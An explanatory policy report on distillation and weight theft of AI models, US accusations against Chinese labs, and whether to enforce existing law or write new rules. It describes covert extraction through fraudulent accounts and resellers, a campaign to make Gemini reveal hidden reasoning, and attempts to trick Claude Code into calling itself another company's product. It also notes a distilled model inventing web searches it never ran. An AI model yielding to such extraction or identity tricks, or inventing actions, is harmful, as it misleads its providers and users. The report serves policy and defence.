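# AI model theft and distillation: should the United States enforce existing law or make new rules?

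## Weight theft, distillation and the choice between enforcement and regulation

AI model theft is the unauthorized copying of an artificial intelligence system that its developer keeps private. In American policy debate, the phrase covers two different acts. Weight theft is taking the file of numbers that makes up a model, and distillation is training a second model on the first one's answers. American AI companies and US security agencies accuse Chinese developers of using disguised accounts to distill American models in bulk. They also fear that hackers or insiders will steal the weights.

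Since April 2026, the White House has issued two memoranda that address the copying of AI models, a House committee has approved a bill on it, and three security agencies have published a joint warning about it. Officials, companies and outside analysts still disagree about whether this copying is a national security matter and whether the government should use existing laws or write new ones.

### Closed models and their weights

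A language model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the model produces useful text. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes them in *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft* (2025) as the values that together encode what a model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

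Some developers publish their models' weights, making the models open-weight, while others keep the weights private. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in April 2026, contains a workable definition of a closed model. The owner withholds the weights, governs the model's use by contract, and gives access only through an interface the owner controls. That interface may be a chat website or an API (application programming interface), through which a customer's software sends a question, or prompt, and receives an answer. The model runs on computers that the provider owns or rents. The customer gets text, and the provider can monitor the traffic and close the customer's account.

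Weight theft removes the provider's control over how the model is used. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on private hardware and retrain it to remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests. The provider cannot stop this by closing an account, and it cannot recall the copy.

Distillation does not take the model's weights. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the model remains a black box to the distiller, who has not broken into the developer's systems or downloaded anything except answers. The distiller has examples of the model's behaviour but must still supply another model, the chips to train it and the engineers to do the work. The resulting model has its own weights and resembles the original on some tasks. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026) that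 distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

Legislators have sometimes failed to distinguish weight theft from distillation. The opening findings of the model theft bill list weights among the things that foreign companies acquire by querying American models, but distillation as companies practise it yields no weights.

### How distillation works

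The distiller first chooses prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, which determine what the second model, known as the student, will learn. A script then sends the prompts to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. Next, the distiller filters the answers, because the teacher makes mistakes that the student would copy. If a problem has a known numerical solution, a simple program can discard every wrong answer. For other problems, the distiller can have another model score the answers or pay people to read them. Finally, in a step called supervised fine-tuning, the distiller trains the student on the remaining question-and-answer pairs, gradually adjusting the student's weights to make each saved answer a more probable response to its question.

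In the technique's older form the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The patient has a fever and a", and the teacher gives "cough" a probability of 60 percent, "rash" 25 percent, "headache" 10 percent and everything else 5 percent. The student computes probabilities of its own, and training reduces the quantity

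−Σ p(w) log q(w),

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for the token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The quantity is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. From this single position the student learns that "cough" fits best, and also that "rash" is a serious alternative and how serious it is.

A customer of a closed model rarely gets that much information. ARI distinguishes white-box distillation, which requires the teacher's parameters, from black-box distillation, which requires only its inputs and outputs. Developers can use white-box distillation on their own models, and so could anyone who had stolen the weights. Everyone else has only the text the model produces. In the example, the customer sees the word "cough" but learns nothing about "rash", so the quantity to reduce becomes −log q("cough"), added up over all the tokens of the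 answer. A distiller could estimate the missing probabilities by asking the same question many times, but each repetition costs money and adds to the traffic the provider can see.

Text is still a rich source of training data when the teacher model writes out its reasoning. A long worked solution shows the order of the steps, the checks, and where a first attempt failed. For this reason, several providers hide their models' full reasoning and display a summary.

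A distiller can also use the teacher, a closed model, as a grader. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The distiller sends the teacher the student's attempts with a marking scheme, and the student learns from the scores alone, without copying any of the teacher's prose. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports grading requests of this sort in the traffic it describes. The company also observed that distillers use closed models to write tens of thousands of distinct tasks for a student to practise on.

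### A worked example from Shanghai

A November 2024 experiment at Shanghai Jiao Tong University shows the text-based method on a small scale. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how far simple distillation could reproduce o1, the OpenAI model that had introduced long step-by-step reasoning two months before. They used olympiad-level mathematics problems with labelled numerical answers, excluding any that depended on an image or asked for a proof. Because OpenAI concealed o1's internal reasoning, they had to word their prompts carefully to obtain long explanations.

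The researchers selected about 5,000 of the answers, each containing a review and correction of earlier steps. They used GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, to translate these into Chinese. The English and Chinese versions together made 10,750 question-and-answer pairs, which they used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. They tested the model before and after training.

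| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA queries | Experts' rating of answers, mostly on planning | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Auto-J queries | Experts' rating of answers, mostly on planning | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| ChineseFactEval, misleading questions | Resistance to false premises | 89.70 | 92.65 |
| ChineseFactEval, general questions | Factual accuracy | 69.08 | 62.65 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | Factual accuracy | 47.08 | 45.76 |
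| SimpleQA | Factual accuracy | 10.58 | 10.41 |
| Flames | Safety of answers | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| WildSafety | Safety of answers | 92.0 | 86.5 |

The student model learned to plan and check its work more, even on subjects far from mathematics, but it gained no knowledge, since solved equations contain few facts about the world. Its factual scores fell, largely because its longer answers included web searches it never ran and results it made up. The tests were small. Three experts rated 100 planning answers, and the drop on WildSafety was 11 questions out of 200.

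The paper's better-known result comes from a separate run on a different student, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, with tens of thousands of distilled examples. That student solved 13 of 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, while OpenAI's o1-preview solved 12. Huang and colleagues wrote in the paper's subtitle that distillation surpassed o1-preview. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce o1, cautions that this does not mean the student beat its teacher. The teacher was o1-mini, which solved 21 of the 30. The comparison also omits the Qwen model's score before distillation, so readers cannot tell from it how much training on OpenAI's answers contributed to the result. Huang and colleagues also warned that the teacher's ability limits how good models trained this way can become.

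The method is economically attractive to a company short of chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that Chinese teams aim to have an American model solve a hard problem in one expensive query, then keep the solution and train on it as often as they like.

### Ordinary and covert distillation

This procedure is common. Anthropic, one of the loudest critics of Chinese distillation, calls the technique widely used and legitimate, and notes that leading developers distill their own large models into cheaper ones for customers. Rivals also distill each other's models. Sokhansanj recalls that Elon Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, conceded that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to one another. No US law forbids distillation as such, but providers restrict it by contract. OpenAI's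 terms limit the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms are similar. The Shanghai researchers cited OpenAI's terms in a footnote, stating that their work was strictly for research and that they would not release all of it.

Developers who distill a model covertly collect its answers in bulk and disguise who is collecting them. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so developers there have to go through someone else. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies buy access through a gray market of resellers known as "transfer stations". Anthropic found that such resellers spread their traffic over thousands of fraudulent accounts and mix it with requests from unrelated customers.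 When the provider bans one account, another replaces it.

A single prompt is weak evidence of distillation. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any business might send. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill. A provider therefore has to infer from patterns of use whether customers are distilling its model, and it can be wrong.

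The model theft bill would allow the government to draw the same inference from signs such as the volume, timing and coordination of the queries. But its definition of a "model extraction attack" covers more than covert distillation. Using fake credentials or evading access controls meets the definition, but breaching a contract term that forbids training on a model's output is also enough by itself. A foreign customer who registered under a real name and broke such a term would meet the definition.

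### Enforcement, new penalties and new regulation

Enforcement means using existing statutes and powers against those who copy models, through prosecutions, lawsuits, sanctions or export blacklisting. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk 2026) argues that Washington already has the legal powers it needs. Calls for "new rules" conflate two other kinds of proposal. New penalties would be statutes aimed at foreign copiers, and the model theft bill is the main example. New regulation would put duties on American companies. ARI, for instance, suggested that policymakers encourage or require AI developers and cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, much as banks must.

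A person can support one of these and oppose another. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy*, published in August 2026, warns that potential adversaries are trying to steal American technology and, in the same list of concerns, calls for changing or removing excessive regulation. An official who holds both views can support sanctions on a Chinese laboratory and reject mandatory identity checks at American ones. Conversely, someone who doubts that sanctions deter companies with little business in the United States may reject them and prefer to make American developers guard their models better. The kind of copying also matters, since identity checks address distillation but do little against a hacker or disloyal employee trying to steal the weights.

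The categories overlap slightly. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), an article in Just Security, acknowledges that penalties on foreigners also burden Americans. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign parties that may not receive US technology without a licence. If the department adds a Chinese developer to the list, American cloud providers must screen their customers for that developer and its affiliates. Full sanctions would also raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

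Much of the punishment in the model theft bill is already available, since the government can blacklist foreign companies and freeze their assets. The bill would add a duty to investigate, a public list of attackers, a required vote on Entity List additions and explicit permission for sanctions in these cases. Its supporters want Congress to make the executive branch examine the problem on a schedule at least as much as they want new powers.

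### What the national security label changes

When copying is treated as a commercial wrong, the injured company is mainly responsible for responding, by banning accounts, suing, or taking its evidence to federal prosecutors. Intelligence and defense agencies become involved when copying is treated as a national security matter. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump ordered the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced American AI, including against "malicious distillation attacks". The agencies may share threat intelligence, stage mock attacks, help vet staff, and strengthen the physical and digital security of data centers. Vetting and data center security matter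 most for weight theft, where the danger comes from insiders and intruders. Trump also told the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on threatening foreign AI, and provided for a classified annex.

So far the label has created no duties for AI companies in this area. Partnerships under the memorandum are voluntary, and the NSA, CISA and FBI only recommended that companies look for suspicious traffic, degrade the answers they give to suspected distillers and share what they learn.

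Foreigners face heavier consequences because the government can act against them without first winning a case in court. The Commerce Department may add a company to the Entity List if officials judge that its conduct is contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block foreign-owned property and prohibit dealings with its owners after declaring a national emergency. That emergency may be based on a threat to the economy rather than to security, so sanctions do not strictly depend on labeling the conduct a national security threat. Entity List decisions depend much more on that label.

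The evidence can also stay secret. A defendant in an ordinary lawsuit sees the other side's evidence and can challenge it. If a sanctioned company goes to court, the government may show classified material to the judge alone under a provision of the emergency powers act (*50 U.S.C. § 1702*, reproduced by OpenJurist). The export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has a matching rule in *§ 756.3 Judicial review of agency action*. Neither provision gives the company a right to a hearing. A Just Security contributor describes the undisclosed records behind such decisions as "legally durable" but sometimes "publicly opaque".

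That opacity makes it hard for outsiders to judge a dispute that depends on facts. They can read the accusation, but they may never see how officials connected a network of accounts to a particular laboratory, or how much the collected answers contributed to the laboratory's model. The model theft bill would require an unclassified report to Congress, which would disclose part of the record, though the report could have a classified annex.

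### Three positions

Fedasiuk wants the government to use its existing powers to sanction Chinese laboratories that commit fraud on an industrial scale, and to leave distillation itself alone. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wants new legislation. Its *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) backs the model theft bill and asks Congress to strengthen it, partly by tying model extraction to trade secret theft. Sokhansanj denies that distillation is theft, and wants the government to pursue fraudulent access while it studies whether distillation adds enough to dangerous capabilities to justify stronger measures.

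## What has been taken, according to the companies and US agencies

All three positions depend on what Chinese developers have done. Most of what outsiders know about that comes from the accusers, which are the American companies that sell the models and the US government. One Chinese company was suspected in January 2025, and by September 2026 US agencies had accused six.

### DeepSeek and the first suspicions

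The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 appeared to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1, yet its reported training cost was roughly $6 million, a small fraction of what American laboratories had invested. Distillation was one possible explanation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an article that favours sanctions, says that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed in 2024 that people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek were pulling large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. After R1 appeared, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained its data without authorization, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI claims DeepSeek distilled US models to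 gain an edge*.

The public learned little about the evidence at that stage. The Just Security article gives no figure for the volume of data and does not explain how Microsoft connected the users to DeepSeek. Heavy API use also does not prove that the answers ended up in R1's training data. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Mahmood (2026) pointed to a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve R1, but external data is a broad category that might not include answers from American models.

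### The February 2026 disclosures

OpenAI made its accusation formally in a letter to the same House committee on 12 February 2026. Its central claim, quoted by the Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Arámburo, was that users of accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, reaching its models through intermediary services that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically.

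NDTV's *OpenAI says Chinese rival DeepSeek distilled US AI models* reported that the charge rests on an internal review of accounts. The passages reporters quoted do not give the number of accounts or queries, or explain how the reviewers connected the accounts to DeepSeek's staff. OpenAI declined to comment further, and neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately responded.

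Google published its own findings on the same day, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The report describes one campaign in which someone used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make the Gemini model disclose its hidden reasoning. Google's analysts inferred from the breadth of the questions that the goal was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognized the campaign while it was running and protected the reasoning, so the case is evidence of an attempt rather than of a large loss.

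Google attributed the extraction attempts to private companies and researchers around the world. It named none of them and did not blame China. In later testimony to Congress, however, Mahmood cited Google's report when he listed the company among those that had accused Chinese firms. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described the attacks that Google reported as the work of Chinese firms (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

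Anthropic made the most detailed disclosure on 23 February. It identified three campaigns, which together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills targeted | Grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
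| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with software tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, coordinating software tools | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for roughly four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1 percent. DeepSeek's share is still about fourteen times the number of question-and-answer pairs the Shanghai researchers used to fine-tune their model. DeepSeek also had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic believes this was probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

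Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily produce. Anthropic therefore relied on links between accounts, which in DeepSeek's case included shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing.

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also move to new models, so the switch is stronger evidence when combined with the metadata than on its own.

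Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions, citing internet addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. It did not publish the logs or identify the researchers and staff it had traced, so readers cannot check how it separated the three companies' requests from those of unrelated customers who used the same resellers. The counts cover traffic that Anthropic judged to be distillation, and do not show how many of the answers were kept after filtering and used in a finished model.

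The company has a stake, since it competes with the firms it accused and used the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips. But Toner, a member of OpenAI's board until 2023, told senators in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, though she thought it unlikely that distillation was the main reason they had kept pace.

None of the three companies had answered Anthropic publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* went to press.

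### Anthropic's letter about Alibaba

In April a White House memorandum made the companies' complaints official, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic made its next accusation, against the technology group Alibaba, in a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, shortly before a hearing on AI. This accusation involved larger numbers than Anthropic's three earlier ones combined.

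Reuters obtained the letter. According to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

Anthropic blamed "operators affiliated with" Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen. The phrase could mean employees, contractors or a reseller working to order, and Freifeld does not say how Anthropic made the connection. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

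### Moonshot and Claude Fable

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot said K3 trailed the best closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but beat the other models it tested. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale, and that the platform could switch quickly between means of access to avoid detection. He also raised Moonshot's use of servers with advanced Nvidia chips, possibly in Thailand, which is a separate matter for export controls.

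The accusation was not aimed at distillation or open models in general. Kratsios praised "legitimate" distillation in the same statement, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction could let the government act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open-weight models. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, used stronger language and called Moonshot's conduct a "heist".

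Kratsios supplied less evidence than Anthropic had in February. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026) pointed out that he did not explain how the government knew K3 had learned from Fable. Anthropic had already attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, and this earlier distillation makes the charge more plausible. It cannot confirm the charge, because Anthropic published that count months before K3 appeared and did not mention Fable.

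Moonshot did not reply to CyberScoop before publication, but its employee Randy Xian responded on X. Xian wrote that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in a record 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the post, along with AI specialists who called the American accusations "political" and "reckless" and complained that officials had not justified them.

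Xian's timeline is a weaker defence than it looks. Freifeld reports that Anthropic disabled Fable worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June, so some customers must have had access before July. Moonshot also didn't need to train all of K3 on Fable's answers. It could have added them near the end, during fine-tuning. The dates do limit the accusation, though, because if Moonshot had access to Fable for only a few weeks, most of the work on K3 must have come from somewhere else.

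On 27 July, after the United States had threatened sanctions, China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). CSET, which translated the statement, observes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the ministry meant to deny only covert distillation.

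The ministry also accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models during research and training, an accusation that became the headline of The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). In the sentence that the German broadcaster DW quotes, the ministry introduced the accusation with a phrase meaning "it is understood" and named no company. It was no better documented than the accusation the ministry was answering. Distilling a Chinese open-weight model would also differ from what Anthropic described, because it doesn't require disguised accounts.

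### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued the broadest accusation so far. They asserted that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted "billions of tokens" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies wrote that the companies had done so "likely with Chinese government awareness".

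The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train its R1 and V3 models, and they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data. They accuse Moonshot of taking "significant" amounts of data from Fable 5 for Kimi K3, and of using GPT-4o for its earlier K2. They say that Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models' programming and customer service dialogue, and that StepFun used versions of both for the coding skills of its Step 4 model. They also say Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

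The accusation against MiniMax goes beyond distillation. The agencies reported that its staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for internal software work, which may break Anthropic's terms but is not distillation. They also reported that staff tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

The advisory contains more detail than earlier government accusations, as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) noted. Most of the detail is about what the companies took and the general methods they used to avoid notice. The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot do not explain how the agencies traced the requests to those companies or know which answers went into which model. Anthropic did describe the types of evidence it had for each company.

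Outsiders cannot see the underlying records, so they can check the advisory only for consistency. In the DeepSeek entry, the agencies date the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until the end of September 2025. The original R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the listed Claude, Gemini or Grok models, so the older GPT models are the only ones on the list it could have learned from. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, which may explain some of the later names. The list also omits o1, the model observers had compared R1 to.

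The Moonshot list has smaller oddities. Its 18 entries include both "Nano Banana" and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, though the first is a nickname for the second. Another entry, GPT-oss-20b, is an open-weight model, which people can use without covert access. These problems suggest that readers should not treat each entry as an established fact, but they don't show that the agencies accused the wrong companies. Anthropic's separate findings support the accusations against four of the six.

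Two of the advisory's claims matter more for policy than the lists. The first is that distillation is the "core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, not merely a supplement to it. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies valued the data, but not how well their models would have performed without it. According to Toner, frontier models are trained on several trillion words of text, so billions of tokens is a small amount by comparison. However, data chosen for fine-tuning can matter far more than its volume suggests. In April, Toner judged that distillation was probably not even the primary factor, which directly contradicts the agencies' claim.

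The other claim is that the Chinese state knew what the country's companies were doing. This is a modest allegation, because a government can know about such activity without ordering it, paying for it or receiving the results. The agencies alleged none of those things in the advisory's summary or its opening section on attribution, and they offered no evidence there that the state knew.

The Chinese government responded the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance. The commerce ministry repeated its July arguments. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American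 ones, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Neither ministry is reported to have addressed the accusation about fraudulent accounts, which the general legitimacy of distillation does not rebut. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report ABC News carried.

### No allegation of stolen weights

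None of these accusations involves the theft of a frontier model's weights. Google reported that during 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models from the government-backed hacking groups it tracks.

Thieves have taken other valuable things from AI companies. Toner told the Senate about an intruder who entered OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. She also cited Linwei Ding, whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. The most recent incident she cited was an April 2026 breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. She did not attribute the OpenAI or Mercor intrusions to China.

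The Mercor hackers took four terabytes of data, and Toner said much of it could probably help train advanced models. She estimated that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes, which would make them difficult but not impossible to smuggle out. The Mercor breach shows that hackers can remove that much data from a company in the AI supply chain, though a frontier developer may guard its weights more closely.

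## The case that existing law is enough if it is enforced

A jury convicted Linwei Ding under the Economic Espionage Act, a 1996 law against stealing trade secrets, for taking Google's files. According to Toner, it was the first conviction under that act on AI-related charges. Ding lived in California, where federal agents could arrest him. The developers accused of covert distillation are in China, and Joe Khawam of the Law Reform Institute wrote in Just Security in March 2026 that they had faced no meaningful legal or commercial consequences. People who think existing law is enough attribute that difference to weak enforcement, which a new statute alone would not fix.

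### Punishing fraud and leaving distillation alone

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser now at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the argument most directly. Washington "already has the necessary legal machinery" to punish covert extraction on an industrial scale, Fedasiuk writes. Fedasiuk distinguishes the training method from how the distiller gained access. A customer who distills openly but breaks a provider's terms usually commits only a civil wrong. Inventing identities, building systems to dodge bans and getting around security controls are more serious. Fedasiuk says this conduct falls under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and the wire fraud statutes, which punish schemes to obtain money or property by deceiving people over electronic communications.

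The argument is easier to make for the theft of model weights than for distillation. Hacking into a developer's systems and taking its confidential files when leaving a job there were both federal crimes long before large language models existed.

Fedasiuk also thinks that distillers steal trade secrets. A single answer from Claude is not secret, but Fedasiuk argues that the model's overall behaviour is, because outsiders can extract it only through a very large number of conversations, which are open only to paying customers who accept the terms. This is the weakest part of the case. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks a trade secret claim against distillation is very unlikely to succeed under current law, though it thinks the use of false identities could support a claim under the CFAA. The rest of Fedasiuk's argument does not depend on the trade secret theory, because fraud is punishable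 whether or not the thing obtained was secret.

Critics often reply that American developers also took other people's work. Anthropic trained on pirated books and paid $1.5 billion to settle the resulting lawsuit. Fedasiuk responds that Anthropic paid because its accusers could sue it in an American court, whereas "there is no forum in which Moonshot will pay anything". Fedasiuk therefore relies less on courts than on measures the executive branch can impose by itself: the Entity List, sanctions under the emergency powers act and limits on the use of American cloud services.

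Few others argue as flatly as Fedasiuk that existing law is enough if it is enforced, but even Fedasiuk wants one new rule, which would make AI services operating in the United States disclose which base model they run on and where they process users' data. Fedasiuk also wants an independent body, such as the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to verify accusations of distillation before anyone imposes sanctions, because so far the evidence has come mostly from the companies that say they were copied.

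Khawam and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) want the government to use its existing powers immediately, but both also support the model theft bill. Han, in *US lawmakers urge Pentagon to add DeepSeek, Xiaomi to China military-linked firms*, reports that nine Republicans, several of them committee chairs, asked the Pentagon in December 2025 to use its existing power to list companies linked to China's military. Their request concerned DeepSeek's alleged military links, so it does not show that they think current law deals adequately with copying.

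The White House has been even vaguer. In his April memorandum, Kratsios promised to explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), but he did not specify which powers. In May, IAPS asked the White House to state which powers it would use and whether they already existed or had to come from Congress.

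### The IAPS memo of March 2026

IAPS had published its first memo on the subject in March, soon after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made their disclosures. It argued that "detection without credible enforcement is unlikely to alter adversary incentives". IAPS reasons that the accused companies presumably knew they were breaking the providers' terms, and went ahead because the expected consequences were trivial compared with the value of what they collected. The disguised accounts support the claim that the companies knew, since a customer who believed the use was permitted would have had little reason to hide it.

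Banning accounts does little to deter resellers, who quickly replace them. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts. Resellers earn more as traffic grows, so they have a reason to keep finding ways in. A provider can block them from its own service, but it cannot shut down the market in which they operate. IAPS concludes that only the government can impose penalties large enough to matter. It also gives a military reason for the government to act, citing a CSET study of more than 9,000 Chinese military procurement requests from 2023 and 2024. The study found that the armed forces were seeking to use AI, including DeepSeek's models.

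The memo makes three proposals, two of which rely on powers the government already has. IAPS first asks the committee that manages the Entity List to consider adding the companies behind distillation campaigns. The committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. BIS would then normally refuse licences to send the listed company chips or other controlled technology. IAPS also expects a listing to make cloud companies and chip distributors warier of dealing with it.

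The second proposal concerns the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA). This law requires the president to identify foreigners who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets that poses a serious threat to national security or the economy. The president must impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on them. People who gave the thieves significant support are also liable, so the law might reach the resellers. The government first sanctioned someone under PAIPA in February 2026, more than three years after it became law, which fits the view that Washington passes laws and then neglects them.

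IAPS asks the government only to "assess the merits" of using PAIPA, because treating a model's capabilities as a trade secret would be a novel interpretation. IAPS later asks Congress to tie model extraction to trade secret theft, which suggests that it doubts whether PAIPA, one of the two existing powers it recommended, is ready to use as it stands.

Its third proposal is for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a defensive framework covering access controls, monitoring, prevention and response. IAPS expects this to help smaller model providers, cloud platforms and resellers of API access, which often lack the largest developers' expertise. IAPS calls the contents minimum standards but proposes no penalty for ignoring them, so the framework would in effect be voluntary.

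### When copying pays

Khawam describes the distillers' position as one of "high expected benefit and near-zero expected cost". That reasoning can be written as an inequality. Let G be what a company gains by copying an ability instead of developing it lawfully, p the chance that the US government punishes the company, and C the cost of the punishment to the company. Copying pays as long as

G > p × C.

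The company keeps G even if the government catches it. Fedasiuk points out that nobody can take back open weights once they are released, so sanctions can only discourage future campaigns.

The numbers below are illustrative and do not estimate any real company's position. In every row the company gains $50 million by copying.

| Situation | Chance of punishment | Cost if punished | Expected cost | Result of copying |
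|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | $400 million | $8 million | Gains $42 million |
| Penalty doubled | 2% | $800 million | $16 million | Gains $34 million |
| Chance raised tenfold | 20% | $400 million | $80 million | Loses $30 million |
| Company with little to lose, always punished | 100% | $30 million | $30 million | Gains $20 million |
| Same company, heavier penalty, punished half the time | 50% | $120 million | $60 million | Loses $10 million |

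Doubling the chance has the same effect as doubling the penalty, because the inequality multiplies the two. Raising the chance does more than raising the penalty only if the chance rises by a larger proportion. That is easy when the chance starts near zero, since going from 2 to 20 percent is a tenfold increase. To make copying unprofitable, the penalty would have to reach $2.5 billion if the chance stayed at 2 percent, but a 12.5 percent chance is enough with the original $400 million penalty.

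The chance of punishment also depends on two things: whether the government identifies the copier and whether it then decides to act. Suppose it identifies 80 percent of copiers and punishes 2.5 percent of those. The overall chance of punishment is then 2 percent, as in the first row. Identifying every copier would raise that chance only to 2.5 percent. If the government still identified 80 percent but punished a quarter of them, the chance would rise to 20 percent. These figures illustrate the memo's claim that better detection achieves little while the government almost never acts on it.

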